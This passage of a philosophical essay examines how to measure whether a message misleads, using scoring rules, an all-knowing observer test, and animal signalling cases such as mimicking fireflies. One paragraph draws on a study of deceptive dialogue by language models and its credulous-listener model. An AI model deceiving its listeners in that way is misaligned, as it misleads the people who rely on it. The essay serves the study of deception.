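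Lewis and Fallis extend the example to any number of false hypotheses, each of which starts out three times as probable as the truth. When *n* of them remain, the Brier penalty is 9*n*(*n* + 1)/(3*n* + 1)². The penalty rises from 1.03 with ten left to 1.05 with five, 1.10 with two and 1.13 with one, and drops to 0 only when the last one is eliminated. They think that eliminating false hypotheses is a large part of how science progresses, and that a rule that counts almost every such step as a loss can't be a measure of accuracy.

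One might answer that good evidence sometimes misleads people. For example, five heads in a row should make anyone suspect that a coin is biased, even if it is fair. Lewis and Fallis reply that five heads favour bias over fairness, whereas the evidence that clears Harry doesn't favour Dick over Tom.

Dunn (2018) argues in *Accuracy, Verisimilitude, and Scoring Rules* that ruling out a falsehood can make someone less accurate. In his example, three claims, A, B and C, are all true. Someone has a credence of 0.8 that only A is false and 0.19 that only A is true, then learns that A is true. Their credence in A rises from 0.2 to 1, but their credences in B and C each fall from about 0.81 to about 0.03. Dunn calls this a bad trade. However, the person's score improves under the logarithmic rule applied to the eight possible combinations of truth values, because their credence that all three claims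 are true rises.

Lewis and Fallis answer that Dunn has confused accuracy with *verisimilitude*, the closeness of a false hypothesis to the truth. A hypothesis that is wrong only about A is closer to the truth than one that is wrong about both B and C. But "Dick did it" and "Harry did it" seem equally far from "Tom did it". For cases like this, Dunn argues separately that committing too heavily to a single falsehood is itself a way of being inaccurate. A detective who is three-quarters sure of Dick has made a more specific mistake than one who divides her suspicion. Dunn admits that different rules put the boundary in different places, and he doesn't argue for any one of them.

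The dispute partly depends on how we measure the effect of evidence on a hypothesis. Lewis and Fallis use ratios of credences. Clearing Harry multiplies the detective's credences in Tom and Dick by the same factor, 1.75, so on their view it is neutral between the two. But if we use odds, the odds on Tom double, from 1:6 to 1:3, while the odds on Dick quadruple, from 3:4 to 3:1, which makes the Brier result look less perverse. Park, in *Evidence and the Epistemic Betterness*, likewise argues that the objection to the Brier rule depends on one version of the principle that evidence favouring the truth over every falsehood should improve one's credences. He shows that the Brier rule satisfies another version, and argues that the version based on ratios has undesirable features.

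There are also more direct arguments for the Brier rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* describes two from 2010, one by Leitgeb and Pettigrew and the other by D'Agostino and Sinigaglia. Pettigrew later argued that we have no intuition about whether inaccuracy is the distance from someone's credences to the truth or from the truth to the credences, so the two distances must be equal. They are equal only under the Brier rule. Dunn replies that a lack of intuitions isn't evidence of symmetry. His reply seems right, and it leaves the choice between the rules unsettled.

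### Accurate about what?

Dunn proposes scoring the receiver's credence in each relevant proposition separately and giving more weight to the propositions that matter more. The weights would depend on the interests of the receiver or of the person doing the scoring.

He gives the example of a forecaster on a day that will be both rainy and windy. Her credence is 0.1 in rain with wind and 0.3 in each of the other three combinations. When she rules out a day with neither, her credences in rain and in wind each rise from 0.4 to 0.57, so she is better informed if she cares about rain and wind separately. But she also becomes more confident that only one of them will occur, and her credence in the truth on that point falls from 0.4 to 0.14, so she is worse informed if that is what she cares about.

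Even without weights, the measured effect in the seeker's case also depends on the question. The witness again says "south", but we can ask how accurate the seeker is about several different things.

| Question | Credence in the true answer | Logarithmic penalty | Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of the four directions is it in? | 1/4 to 1/3 | 1.39 to 1.10 | 0.75 to 0.89 |
| Is it in the north or somewhere else? | 1/4 to 1/3 | 1.39 to 1.10 | 1.13 to 0.89 |
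| Is it in the south or somewhere else? | 3/4 to 1/3 | 0.29 to 1.10 | 0.13 to 0.89 |
| Which direction is it in, and is the witness helpful or hostile? | 1/12 to 1/3 | 2.48 to 1.10 | 0.97 to 0.89 |
| Is it on the north–south line or the east–west line? | 1/2 to 1 | 0.69 to 0 | 0.50 to 0 |

The two rules give conflicting results only for the four directions. Both show that the witness has misled the seeker about whether the object is in the south and informed him about everything else in the table. Even the Brier rule shows an improvement once the possibilities include the witness's motives. Her answer then only rules out six of the eight combinations and leaves the other two in the same proportion as before.

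So the choice of question can matter more than the choice of rule. The last row could be the one that matters to the seeker. Suppose he must choose between a north-south road and an east-west road, and will search all of the one he chooses. Before he meets the witness, he has an even chance of choosing the right road. After she says "south", he is certain to choose it, so her message leads him to the object even though she meant to hinder him.

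### The all-knowing observer

The LessWrong post on formalizing deception tests how a message affects the receiver's decision. In its example, a police officer interviews a murder suspect and must decide whether to convict him. She wants to convict him only if he is guilty, while he wants to go free either way.

| The suspect is | If the officer convicts him | If she lets him go |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty | Officer 1, suspect −1 | Officer −1, suspect 1 |
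| Innocent | Officer −1, suspect −1 | Officer 1, suspect 1 |

The post then adds an observer called Judy, who has the same goals as the officer but knows whether the suspect is guilty and how each of the officer's observations affects the chance of a conviction. A set of observations is deceptive if Judy would rather the officer decided with no memory of it. Judy doesn't actually remove any observations, because the officer might then work out the truth from what was missing.

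If the probability of conviction is *p*, the officer's expected payoff is 2*p* − 1 when the suspect is guilty and 1 − 2*p* when he is innocent. Suppose he is guilty and a convincing false alibi lowers the probability of conviction from 0.9 to 0.4. The officer's expected payoff then falls from 0.8 to −0.2. Judy would remove the alibi, so it is deceptive, as one would expect.

The results are stranger when the suspect is innocent. Suppose he truthfully admits that he was with the victim shortly before the murder, but invents an alibi for the time of the murder because he doesn't think anyone will believe his real one. The officer doesn't realize that the invented alibi is false. The following probabilities are made up.

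| What the officer has to go on | Probability of conviction | Officer's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| The admission and the false alibi | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| The false alibi only | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| The admission only | 0.7 | −0.4 |
| Neither | 0.3 | 0.4 |

Judy would remove the suspect's honest admission because the officer's expected payoff would then rise from 0.2 to 0.8, so the admission is deceptive. The post calls facts like this "inconvenient truths". The alibi is a lie, but it is not deceptive, because Judy would keep it to prevent the officer's expected payoff from falling to −0.4.

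An inconvenient truth can reasonably count as deceptive in the effect sense, since Steffi's true remark about the Friday talk also misled Paul. The result for the alibi is harder to accept, because the lie gave the officer a false belief about where the suspect was. The test doesn't detect that belief because it happens to push her towards the right decision. If she also had to decide where to look for witnesses, the same lie could send her to the wrong place, and Judy might then want to remove it.

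Whether the alibi counts as deceptive also depends on whether the officer believes it. Suppose she sees through it, takes it as a sign of guilt, and becomes 90% likely to convict. Judy would then remove it to bring the probability back down to 70%. So this measure would count an innocent suspect's false alibi as deceptive only if the officer disbelieved it.

#### Sets and their parts

Judy may want to remove a set of observations even though she has no reason to remove only part of it. Suppose two neighbours independently mistake an innocent suspect for the murderer, and the officer would be 80% likely to convict after hearing either neighbour or both. Removing one neighbour's statement would leave the probability at 80%, so neither statement is deceptive by itself. But the pair is deceptive, because removing both would lower the probability to 20%.

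Conversely, two messages can each be deceptive even though the pair isn't. Suppose an innocent suspect first says that he was at home and later says that he was at the cinema. After hearing both stories, the officer is 60% likely to convict. This would fall to 20% if the officer heard only one story, but rise to 70% with no alibi, because of other evidence. Judy would remove either story, so each is deceptive, but the pair isn't, because removing both would make a wrongful conviction more likely.

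So counting deceptive observations doesn't measure how badly the officer has been led astray. Neither neighbour's statement would add to the count, although the two together make a wrongful conviction much more likely. A better measure would be how much the officer's expected payoff would rise if Judy could remove any set of observations she chose. With the two neighbours, it would rise from −0.6 to 0.6.

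#### Officers who decide badly

The test also depends entirely on how the officer responds to what she observes. If she irrationally convicts anyone wearing a green tie, then a green tie is deceptive when an innocent man wears it but not when a guilty man does. According to the post, if the officer's decisions were an arbitrary function of her observations, Judy's classifications would also seem random.

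If the interview is repeated, and Judy tells the officer after each case whether the officer decided correctly, the officer can adjust, and on average fewer observations should be deceptive. But after any finite number of cases, the officer may have picked up a superstition. If every guilty suspect so far happened to yawn and scratch his ear, she might start convicting people for it. Even an ideal officer would make mistakes, because guilty and innocent people sometimes behave in the same way.

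#### A falsehood that corrects a falsehood

The commenter used the example of Bob's falsehood about motor oil, which rid Alice of her belief in the dragon, to object that the test leaves out people's preferences about being lied to. Alice might reasonably want Bob never to lie to her, even when a lie would make her beliefs more accurate, or she might not mind such lies. The commenter said the formalism gives her no way to express either preference.

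Whether Bob's remark misleads Alice overall depends on how much each question matters to her. Suppose the remark lowers her credence in the dragon from 0.9 to 0.1 and raises her credence in his claim about motor oil from 0.1 to 0.9. Her Brier penalty on the garage question falls from 1.62 to 0.02, and her penalty on the oil question rises from 0.02 to 1.62. With equal weights, the total doesn't change. If Alice cares more about what is in her garage than about what dragons dislike, Bob has informed her. If she is deciding whether to go into the garage to fetch her car, Judy would leave Bob's remark alone.

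But none of this addresses Alice's wish that Bob be honest with her. Her wish isn't about the accuracy of her beliefs or the quality of her decisions, so the same objection applies to the accuracy rules. One could give Alice a payoff that depends on whether Bob believes what he tells her, but the test would then measure his conduct as well as its effects. The example is a good objection to a complete definition of deception, but a weaker one to a measure of the effect sense, which is supposed to leave out Bob's honesty.

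### What each measure needs

All of these measures require knowing the truth, so the receiver usually can't apply them when she hears the message. Carol also can't expect a message to mislead her on balance. Before Ben speaks, her Brier penalty is 0.5. She thinks he has a four-in-five chance of being right, so she expects a penalty of 0.8 × 0.08 + 0.2 × 1.28 = 0.32 after he speaks. This holds generally because, as Lewis and Fallis note, conditionalizing on new evidence minimizes a person's expected penalty under any strictly proper rule. If Ben names the wrong time, her penalty rises to 1.28, but only someone who knows the right time can tell.

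A measure also needs a baseline. The accuracy rules as used here compare the receiver's credences before and after the message, while Judy compares decisions made with and without an observation. These baselines can give different results. Suppose Ben truthfully says "five" and Carol's credence in five rises from 0.5 to 0.8, but she would have read the timetable and become certain if he had kept quiet. She is more accurate than she was before, but less accurate than she would have been without his message. Judy's version doesn't resolve this case either, unless we specify whether the receiver would have looked for other evidence.

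The receiver's response to a message can also be hard to discover. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025), which formalizes deception by language models in conversation, has to assume a model of the listener to estimate some of its quantities. This "naïve" listener believes whatever the speaker says about a feature with probability 1 − ε. Suppose he is evenly divided on a yes-or-no question and receives a false answer. If ε is 0.1, his credence in the truth falls from 0.5 to 0.1, and his Brier penalty rises from 0.5 to 1.62. If ε is 0.4, his credence falls only to 0.4, and his penalty rises to 0.72. If ε is 0.5, he learns nothing from the message and isn't misled. Fallis and Lewis assume an ideally responsive receiver rather than a credulous one, though credulous listeners are perhaps the easiest to mislead.

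Only Judy's test explicitly needs a goal, so it counts a loss of accuracy only if the loss affects the decision. If Carol's credence in the correct time falls from 0.9 to 0.6, she becomes less accurate but still goes to the platform at that time, and an ally who wanted her to catch the train would have no reason to intervene. Sobel's notion of damage also concerns worse decisions. The accuracy rules would count Carol's loss, but someone still has to choose which possibilities to distinguish and how much each matters, and it is hard to see how to do that without asking what the receiver wants to know.

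## Can a signal deceive receivers who expect deception?

A receiver who expects some deception can allow for it, as Carol does when she gives only an 80% probability to the time Ben names. This is probably the hardest problem for the effect sense, because some of the best-known deceivers in nature don't seem to make their victims' probabilities less accurate if the victims make the right allowance.

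### The firefly's flash

A female firefly of the genus *Photuris* may imitate the mating signal of *Photinus* females, lure in a *Photinus* male and eat him. *Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!* simplifies this to a firefly entering a new area that contains a potential mate with probability 1/3, a predator with probability 1/6 and nothing of interest with probability 1/2. At first only mates flash, so a firefly that sees a flash can be certain that a mate is there. Then a mutant predator starts flashing too. Its flash lowers the probability that its prey assigns to a predator from 1/6 to 0, although a predator is there, so the flash clearly misleads the prey.

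Over many generations the prey adapt. If every predator now flashes, as every mate does, a flash rules out only the empty area. The remaining probabilities, 1/3 for a mate and 1/6 for a predator, scale up to 2/3 and 1/3. A predator's flash doubles the probability of the truth, which lowers the logarithmic penalty from 1.79 to 1.10 and the Brier penalty from 1.06 to 0.89. As with the empty third cup, the evidence rules out one false possibility and leaves the ratio between the others unchanged.

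In 2019 Fallis and Lewis accepted the consequence. They agreed that the flash seems deceptive, but concluded that a predator whose prey have adapted is only being sneaky. They considered two ways of avoiding this conclusion. One is to say that a signal can mislead without making anyone's probabilities less accurate, but then the empty cup might mislead too. The other is to count preventing someone from learning more as deception, but most philosophers would call that keeping someone in the dark.

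Their conclusion depends on predators flashing as reliably as mates do. Suppose only some predators flash, and the prey's probabilities reflect the correct proportion. The table shows what happens when a predator flashes. Before the flash, the probability of a predator is 0.17, the logarithmic penalty is 1.79 and the Brier penalty is 1.06.

| Share of predators that flash | Probability of a predator after a flash | Logarithmic penalty | Brier penalty |
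|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.05 | 3.04 | 1.81 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 1.61 | 1.28 |
| 100% | 0.33 | 1.10 | 0.89 |

The flash misleads fully adapted prey as long as fewer than 40% of predators use it, by the logarithmic rule, or fewer than about 75%, by the Brier rule. So prey can expect deception, estimate its frequency correctly and still become less accurate when they see a deceptive flash.

The prey's decision can also get worse while its probabilities improve. Suppose the prey's payoffs are 6 for mating, −6 for being eaten, −4 for a wasted trip and 0 for staying away. Without a flash, approaching has an expected value of 2 − 1 − 2 = −1, so the prey stays away. After a flash, with every predator flashing, the expected value is 4 − 2 = 2, so the prey approaches and the predator eats it. Judy, the all-knowing observer, would remove the flash, so it is deceptive on her test. But this depends on the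 payoffs. If a wasted trip had a payoff of 0, the prey would approach even without the flash, and Judy would have no reason to interfere.

### How should we divide the possibilities?

The result for partial mimicry depends on treating "predator" as a single possibility. When 10% of predators flash, a flash lowers the probability of a predator from 1/6 to 1/21. If we separate predators that flash from predators that don't, the same flash raises the probability of a flashing predator from 1/60 to 1/21.

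The possibilities can always be divided finely enough that each specifies what the sender will do. A signal then rules out only false possibilities, those in which she would have done something else. If eliminating falsehoods is never misleading, as Fallis and Lewis hold, no signal could mislead a receiver who had the right expectations. Under this division, almost nothing would count as deception in the effect sense except the errors of naive receivers.

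A coarser division has the opposite effect. Since the prey is looking for a mate, we might ask only whether there is one. When a predator flashes, the true answer is "no mate", and the flash lowers its probability from 2/3 to 1/3. With only two possibilities, this is a loss of accuracy on any reasonable measure. A commenter under *Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!* made a similar point. This error seems to be what makes the flash useful to the predator. Any other signal would have informed the prey better.

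We need a justification for choosing a division that makes a signal misleading. If a ball is under the first of three cups, seeing that the third is empty lowers the probability that the ball is not under the second, from 2/3 to 1/2, even though it is in fact not there. The evidence is misleading for someone who cares only about the second cup, but that would be a strange reason to call it misleading in general. In the prey's case, its interest in finding a mate seems a good justification.

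The flash's effect also depends on what the prey believed beforehand. If the prey already knew that some firefly was present, it would put the probability of a mate at 2/3 both before and after the flash. The flash would then neither inform nor mislead it, even about mates.

Another commenter used a human example to test the idea that receivers can fully allow for lies. In the example, 49% of people are good and tell the truth, 49% are evil and tell the truth, and 2% are evil and lie. You ask a stranger, "Are you good?", and the stranger says yes. Only the good people and the liars would say yes, so the probability that the stranger is good is 49/51, or about 96%, and the probability that the stranger is an evil liar is 2/51, or about 4%.

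If the stranger is a liar, the probability of "evil liar" has risen from 2% to about 4%. But the probability that the stranger is evil, which is presumably what you wanted to know before making friends, has fallen from 51% to about 4%. The accuracy rules also disagree about the three original groups. The logarithmic penalty falls from 3.91 to 3.24, while the Brier penalty rises from 1.44 to 1.85.

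One reply was that strategic evil people would all lie. Then you would learn nothing from a "yes", and the stranger would still be 51% likely to be evil. But as the commenter answered, someone might be willing to kick puppies but unwilling to lie. If even a few evil people answer truthfully, a "yes" makes the stranger less likely to be evil. Another reply was that the example relies on a meaning of "liar" before it explains what the signals mean. That doesn't affect the calculation, because we can describe the smallest group as evil people who answer "yes". The example shows that receivers with correct expectations can still be wrong about the question they care about.

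### Can the signal have a false meaning?

We can also explain what is wrong with the predator's flash by giving it a meaning separate from the probabilities it conveys. If it means "mate here", it is false when a predator sends it, however well the prey have adapted.

Skyrms and Barrett (2019), in *Propositional content in signals*, derive this meaning from the situations in which sender and receiver want the same outcome. They divide what the sender knows into the state of the world and the context of the interaction, and take the meaning from the equilibrium, or approximate equilibrium, in contexts where interests do not conflict. When a receptive *Photinus* female flashes, both she and the male benefit if he comes, so the flash means that she is a receptive *Photinus* female, and a predator that copies it sends a false signal.

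On Skyrms and Barrett's account, a signal keeps its meaning even when it is often misused. "Wolf" would still mean wolf if most cries of "wolf" were false, and they note that most alarm calls are false in some species. They also describe Brandon Wheeler's study of capuchin monkeys, in which researchers put pieces of banana on platforms. Subordinate monkeys gave false predator alarms to drive dominant ones away from the food. The nearby dominant monkeys fled only about 40% of the time, so the alarms worked without being fully trusted. But if there is no context in which interests agree, the account assigns the signal no meaning.

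Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao (2017), in *Content in Simple Signalling Systems*, define a signal's content by payoffs instead. Their baseline is what the sender and receiver would each get if the receiver ignored all signals and chose the best single act. A signal's *functional content* consists of the states in which the sender uses the signal and the receiver's usual response gives both parties more than this baseline. A state gets more weight the more probable it is given the signal and the more it benefits the parties. A signal has functional content only at an equilibrium.

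Their main example involves males of high or low quality. Males always prefer to mate, but females gain only from mating with high-quality males.

| Male | Female mates with him | She refuses |
|---|---|---|
| High quality | Male 2, female 2 | Male 1, female 1 |
| Low quality | Male 2, female 0 | Male 1, female 1 |

Displaying reduces a high-quality male's payoff by 1/4 and a low-quality male's by 1/2. Suppose a quarter of males are high-quality. In one equilibrium, all high-quality males and a third of low-quality males display, and females accept half of the displaying males. Among every twelve males, three of high quality and three of low quality display, so a displaying male is equally likely to be either. A female's expected payoff is 1 whether she accepts or refuses him. A low-quality male's expected payoff from displaying is 1.5 minus 0.5, or 1, the same as his payoff from not displaying.

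Both parties do better than their baseline of 1 only when the displaying male is of high quality, so the display means that he is of high quality. When a low-quality male displays, the display is false. Shea and colleagues call this deception if the female accepts him and attempted deception if she doesn't. Even without their theory of meaning, we can see that the display misleads her, because it lowers the probability that he is of low quality from 3/4 to 1/2. This happens even though she knows exactly how often males cheat. Fallis and Lewis agree that this is deception on their own view.

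The theory makes more difference for the fireflies. Skyrms and Barrett apply it and find that predators and mates both benefit when the male approaches, but he benefits only if he finds a mate. The overlap is "mate", which matches their own result.

The problem of dividing the possibilities comes up here as well. Shea and colleagues discuss a signal that senders use in two states. In one state the receiver's response benefits only the sender, and in the other it benefits only the receiver. The response never benefits both, so the signal has no shared content. Merging the two states would give it shared content, but Shea and colleagues have no settled rule for when to merge states. An overly permissive rule would count every signal that withholds information as perfectly informative.

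Fallis and Lewis (2021), in *Animal deception and the content of signals*, reversed their view of mimicry. They still say that the receiver learns something true, that it is facing either the real thing or a mimic. But on their new account of propositional content, mimicry misleads and deceives the receiver. They argue that earlier accounts of content give the wrong results for some signals. According to *Deception as Mimicry*, they also treat the twigs that stick insects imitate as "degenerate senders" with "constant interests", so that the theory can cover camouflage.

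A signal's false meaning doesn't show that any receiver is less accurate. Prey that assign a probability of 2/3 to a mate and 1/3 to a predator have the odds exactly right, whatever the flash means. These theories establish something closer to lying in Sobel's sense, which depends on a message's accepted meaning and not on its effect. *Deception as Mimicry* tries to connect false meaning to receiver error by requiring the receiver to form a representation with false content. That requirement may fit an insect whose brain registers "mate" whenever it sees the flash, but it fits less well for a cautious person who correctly thinks the odds are two to one.

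### A lie that misleads at equilibrium

Fallis and Lewis give an example of a signal that misleads well-informed receivers, and their example doesn't rely on any theory of meaning. They take a game from Skyrms and illustrate it with an imaginary species in which one third of females are terrestrial, one third amphibious and one third purely aquatic. A female signals her type to a male, who then chooses where to mate. The table lists her payoff first.

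| Female's type | Dry land | Water | Beach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrestrial | 2, 10 | 0, 0 | 10, 8 |
| Amphibious | 0, 0 | 2, 10 | 10, 8 |
| Aquatic | 0, 0 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |

In Signaling System 1.2, terrestrial females say "terrestrial" 7/9 of the time and "amphibious" 2/9 of the time. Amphibious females do the reverse, and aquatic females always tell the truth. A male who hears "terrestrial" therefore assigns a probability of 7/9 to the female being terrestrial, 2/9 to amphibious and 0 to aquatic. His average payoff would be 7.8 on dry land and 8 on the beach, so he chooses the beach. He also chooses it when he hears "amphibious". Every female gets 10, the most she can get, and no male can do better, so this is an equilibrium.

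When an amphibious female says "terrestrial", the probability that she is amphibious falls from 1/3 to 2/9. This shift is misleading on every proposed measure of accuracy. The male isn't naive, since he responds to the true frequency of lies.

One of the example's two weaknesses is that it depends on treating amphibious females as a single group. If we separate the liars from the truth-tellers, the probability of an amphibious liar starts at 1/3 × 2/9 = 2/27 and rises to 2/9. The male is choosing where to mate, so it is natural to ask about the female's type, but grouping females by type is the same kind of choice we had to make for the fireflies.

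The other weakness is that the female does no better by lying than by sending a vaguer signal. If terrestrial and amphibious females all sent the same signal, the male would think the two types equally likely and still go to the beach. The low-quality male's display is a more convincing case, because it sometimes gets him a mate who would have refused him if he had not displayed.

### Would the signal survive more of the same?

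Godfrey-Smith proposes a test based on how a use of a signal affects the arrangement between senders and receivers, rather than on the signal's accuracy. Some uses help to maintain the arrangement, but a use that would undermine it by becoming more common is deceptive. In the firefly example, males benefit from approaching a flash only while predators send fewer than half of the flashes. If predators became much more numerous, males would do better to ignore flashes.

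Fallis and Lewis make the test precise by asking whether receivers would do better to respond differently if senders became more likely to use the signal in a given state. This is awkward for the firefly case, because if every predator already flashes, the probability of flashing can't increase. To reach Godfrey-Smith's verdict, we have to imagine more predators rather than more flashing by existing ones.

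Their own counterexamples come from Signaling System 1.2. If amphibious females always say "terrestrial", the probability that a female who sends that signal is amphibious rises to 9/16, but the male still gets 8 from going to the beach, compared with 5.6 from going to the water. He has no reason to change his response, so the lie passes the test even though it misleads him.

The test can also count an honest signal as deceptive. An amphibious female who says "amphibious" raises the probability that she is amphibious from 1/3 to 7/9. But if amphibious females said it more than 8/9 of the time, the probability would pass 4/5 and the male would do better to take them to the water, so the honest signal undermines the arrangement.

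Fallis and Lewis are not quite right to describe the male in this case as no longer listening on the grounds that he would also choose the water if he had heard nothing. With so few amphibious females now claiming to be terrestrial, he should believe that claim too and choose dry land. He pays more attention to the signals than before, and the females no longer benefit from having confused him. So the example counts against Godfrey-Smith's test as he worded it, but leaves open a narrower version that would apply only to uses that give receivers a reason to ignore the signal.

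McWhirter (2016), in *Behavioural Deception and Formal Models of Communication*, defines deception by comparing a sender with the average sender in the population. As Fallis and Lewis explain his definition, receivers know how the average sender uses a signal. A sender *misuses* it when the true state is more probable given the signal from her than given the same signal from an average sender, and some false state is less probable. Receivers would therefore be better informed if they knew her own strategy. Deception also requires that she benefit. If most people say "I love you" only when they mean it, someone who says it falsely to gain an advantage fits this description well.

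But if all females follow Signaling System 1.2, none of them departs from the average, even though an amphibious female who says "terrestrial" still misleads the male. McWhirter's definition would therefore not count a lie as deception if everyone told it equally often.

Misuse can also be informative. Suppose an average sender's signal moves the probabilities of three states from 1/3 each to 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. An unusual sender uses it in the first two states but never in the third. Receivers who knew this would move to 0.5, 0.5 and 0. When she sends the signal in the first state, she meets both conditions for misuse, but receivers still raise their probability for the true state from 1/3 to 0.4, and their probabilities are more accurate overall. This is possible because the definition of misuse compares the receiver's probabilities with those he would have if he knew her habits, while the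 accuracy rules compare them with those he had before the signal.

### Could everyone deceive all the time?

Kant claimed that universal deception is impossible. Skyrms thought he had refuted this with an equilibrium in which every signal is deceptive. Fallis and Lewis reply that the signals in his example only rule out false possibilities, so none of them misleads anyone. Martínez similarly objects in *Deception as Cooperation* that Skyrms's theory classes some perfectly cooperative signalling as deceptive.

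Signaling System 1.2 doesn't refute Kant either. Females mislead males in about 15% of encounters (2/3 × 2/9 = 4/27) and inform them in the rest. The average logarithmic penalty falls from 1.10 to 0.35.

A signal cannot mislead correctly adapted receivers every time it is used. After the signal, these receivers give each state a probability equal to how often it occurs when senders use that signal. Under any strictly proper accuracy measure, these probabilities have a lower average penalty, over all uses of the signal, than any others, including the ones receivers started with. If the signal made receivers less accurate every time, their average penalty would instead be higher than if they had kept their original probabilities. So the signal must sometimes inform them or leave them as they were.

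A signal can mislead receivers most of the time even when they expect deception. Suppose a predator is near a flock of birds 1% of the time and a bird always gives the alarm, but greedy birds give false alarms another 4% of the time. An alarm then means a 20% chance of a predator. Four in five alarms mislead the flock, because they lower the probability of safety from 99% to 80% when there is no danger. The birds may still be right to flee, since a predator is twenty times as likely as usual. But if every alarm were false, birds adapted to this would treat an alarm as a sign of safety and would no longer be misled.

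This supports Kant's claim only for the effect sense, and only for receivers who have had time to adapt. Newcomers can be wrong every time. If Ben always knew the right time and always named the other one, he would mislead Carol every day until she stopped trusting him. The argument also doesn't limit how many people can try to deceive. If everyone lied whenever they spoke and nobody listened, every statement could be deceptive in the intent sense without misleading anyone.

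## What separates deception from accident when nobody intends it?

Biologists say that some fireflies deceive their prey, although a firefly presumably has no intentions about what its prey believes. They don't say the same of a monkey that mistakes a bush for a leopard and gives the alarm, even though its call misleads the group. They separate these cases without mentioning intentions by asking whether the signal's misleading effect helps explain why the signal keeps occurring. If it does, the signal isn't an accident.

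The same thing can happen among people. Suppose a chain of grocers has 100 scales, of which 80 are accurate, 10 read heavy and 10 read light. Managers replace the scale in any shop that takes too little money for the stock it sells, but they never investigate shops that take too much. If new scales have the same mix of faults, the managers will keep replacing light ones until the chain has about 89 accurate scales, 11 heavy ones and no light ones. Nobody means to overcharge customers, and it may be that nobody knows it is happening, but the heavy scales stay in use because they make customers pay too much.

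### Does the sender benefit?

The biologists William Searcy and Stephen Nowicki, like Skyrms, distinguish deception from accident by whether the sender benefits. As Fallis and Lewis explain, selection or learning can reinforce signals that benefit the sender, so the benefit can explain why misleading signals recur. But suppose Ben tells Carol the wrong time by honest mistake, she misses the train, and he gets the last seat. He has benefited, but this doesn't make him more likely to make such mistakes in future.

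Skyrms also says the sender benefits at the receiver's expense, though he doubts much depends on this condition. Fallis and Lewis would leave it out. People tell white lies for the hearer's own good, and the harm to a receiver doesn't help explain why anyone misled him.

We also need to know what the sender's payoff should be compared with. Skyrms compares it with what she would get if the receiver knew the truth. Fallis and Lewis argue that this is the wrong comparison. Their example, Game 2, is a variant of their mating game with only two types of female, terrestrial and amphibious, in equal numbers. The female's payoff again comes first.

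| Female's type | Dry land | Water | Beach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrestrial | 12, 10 | 0, 0 | 12, 6 |
| Amphibious | 4, 0 | 0, 10 | 12, 6 |

Terrestrial females say "terrestrial" 3/4 of the time and otherwise give a neutral call. Amphibious females say "terrestrial" 3/8 of the time, "amphibious" 3/8 of the time, and give the neutral call the rest of the time. A male who hears "terrestrial" has a credence of 2/3 that the female is terrestrial, so he chooses dry land, where he expects 6.7, over the beach, where he would get 6. If he hears "amphibious", he chooses the water. If he hears the neutral call, his credence is split evenly between the two types, and he goes to the beach.

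When an amphibious female says "terrestrial", the male's credence in the truth falls from 1/2 to 1/3. She gets 4 and he gets 0, whereas if he knew her type, she would get 0 and he would get 10. Her call therefore meets all of Skyrms's conditions for deception. But the neutral call would have given her 12 without misleading him. An amphibious female's average payoff is 3/8 × 4 + 3/8 × 0 + 1/4 × 12 = 4.5, so the misleading call does worse than average. In the standard evolutionary model, signals that do better than average spread and the others decline, so this call would become rarer. She benefits from it in Skyrms's sense, but the benefit doesn't explain why she gives it.

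Fallis and Lewis consider whether the whole strategy might explain the misleading call instead. Females would receive an average payoff of 6 if they always revealed their type, 8.25 if they used the mixed strategy, and 12 if they only ever gave the neutral call. If the females used to reveal their types, switching to the mixed strategy made them better off, and the misleading call could be deceptive. If they used to give only the neutral call, switching made them worse off and looks like a mistake. So the same call, with the same payoffs, might be deceptive in one population and accidental in another, depending on which strategy the females used before.

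Skyrms's comparison can also miss deception. In another of Fallis and Lewis's games, females have only two calls, one for terrestrial females and one shared by amphibious and aquatic females. Males respond to the shared call as they would to an aquatic female, which gives an amphibious female a payoff of 2. She gets 5 if she claims to be terrestrial, so the false claim spreads, and it misleads males as long as only some amphibious females make it. But she would get 10 if the male knew her type, so by Skyrms's comparison she gains nothing by misleading him. It seems better to compare her payoff with what she would get from the other signals she could send.

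### Misleading as a function

In *Deception: a functional account*, Artiga and Paternotte (2018) make history part of the definition of deception. They use "function" for the effect that explains why something exists. Hearts pump blood and make thumping noises, but only the pumping explains why animals have hearts, so only the pumping is their function. On their account, a state is deceptive if it has the function of misinforming someone (or of keeping information from them) and does so. They use "state" broadly, to cover appearances and behaviour as well as signals.

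This excludes the monkey's mistake. Alarm calls exist because they have been right about predators often enough, so a mistaken alarm misinforms without having the function of misinforming. The heavy scales are more complicated, because the factory presumably made them to weigh accurately. But Artiga and Paternotte think it is reasonable to consider what has recently kept a trait going, not only how it began. The heavy scales have stayed on the counter because customers believe them and overpay, so their readings count as deceptive.

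Because the definition doesn't mention signals, it covers camouflage, as well as a fish in Lake Malawi that plays dead to attract small scavengers and then attacks them. Because it doesn't mention benefits, it also allows for deceivers who lose by deceiving. Artiga and Paternotte cite an experiment by Erat and Gneezy in which a non-negligible share of participants would tell a lie that hurt themselves a little and helped others significantly. They could not find a comparable case among other animals, but they think imaginary cases are enough to show that a definition shouldn't rule out such deceivers. For example, an ant might mark a queen with an intruder's scent so that her own workers killed her, which would harm both the ant and the workers.

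The same two philosophers later proposed a narrower definition in *Deception as Mimicry*. One thing mimics another if its function is to produce the same representation in the receiver as the original does, by partially copying it. The mimicry is deceptive if its function is to produce that representation with false content. A stick insect, for example, makes a predator represent a twig where there is none. The resemblance between viceroy and monarch butterflies is not deceptive under this definition, because both taste unpleasant and a bird that represents either as unpleasant is right.

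The new definition leaves out some cases. Some animals have markings that break up their outline, so predators misjudge their shape. The earlier paper treats these markings as a source of misinformation, but the later one says they don't mimic anything, so they apparently can't be deceptive mimicry. Whether lies fit the definition depends on what counts as a copy. Ben's "six" is presumably a copy of what an honest person would say if the train left at six.

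### The snake that plays dead

Krstić applies the idea of function to people as well as animals. He illustrates it with the western hog-nosed snake, which plays dead when a predator threatens it, and he describes its behaviour with four conditions:

1. playing dead has a beneficial result, which is that it deters predators;
2. it produces this result by misleading them;
3. misleading is the function of playing dead;
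4. playing dead does mislead the predators, partly because that is its function.

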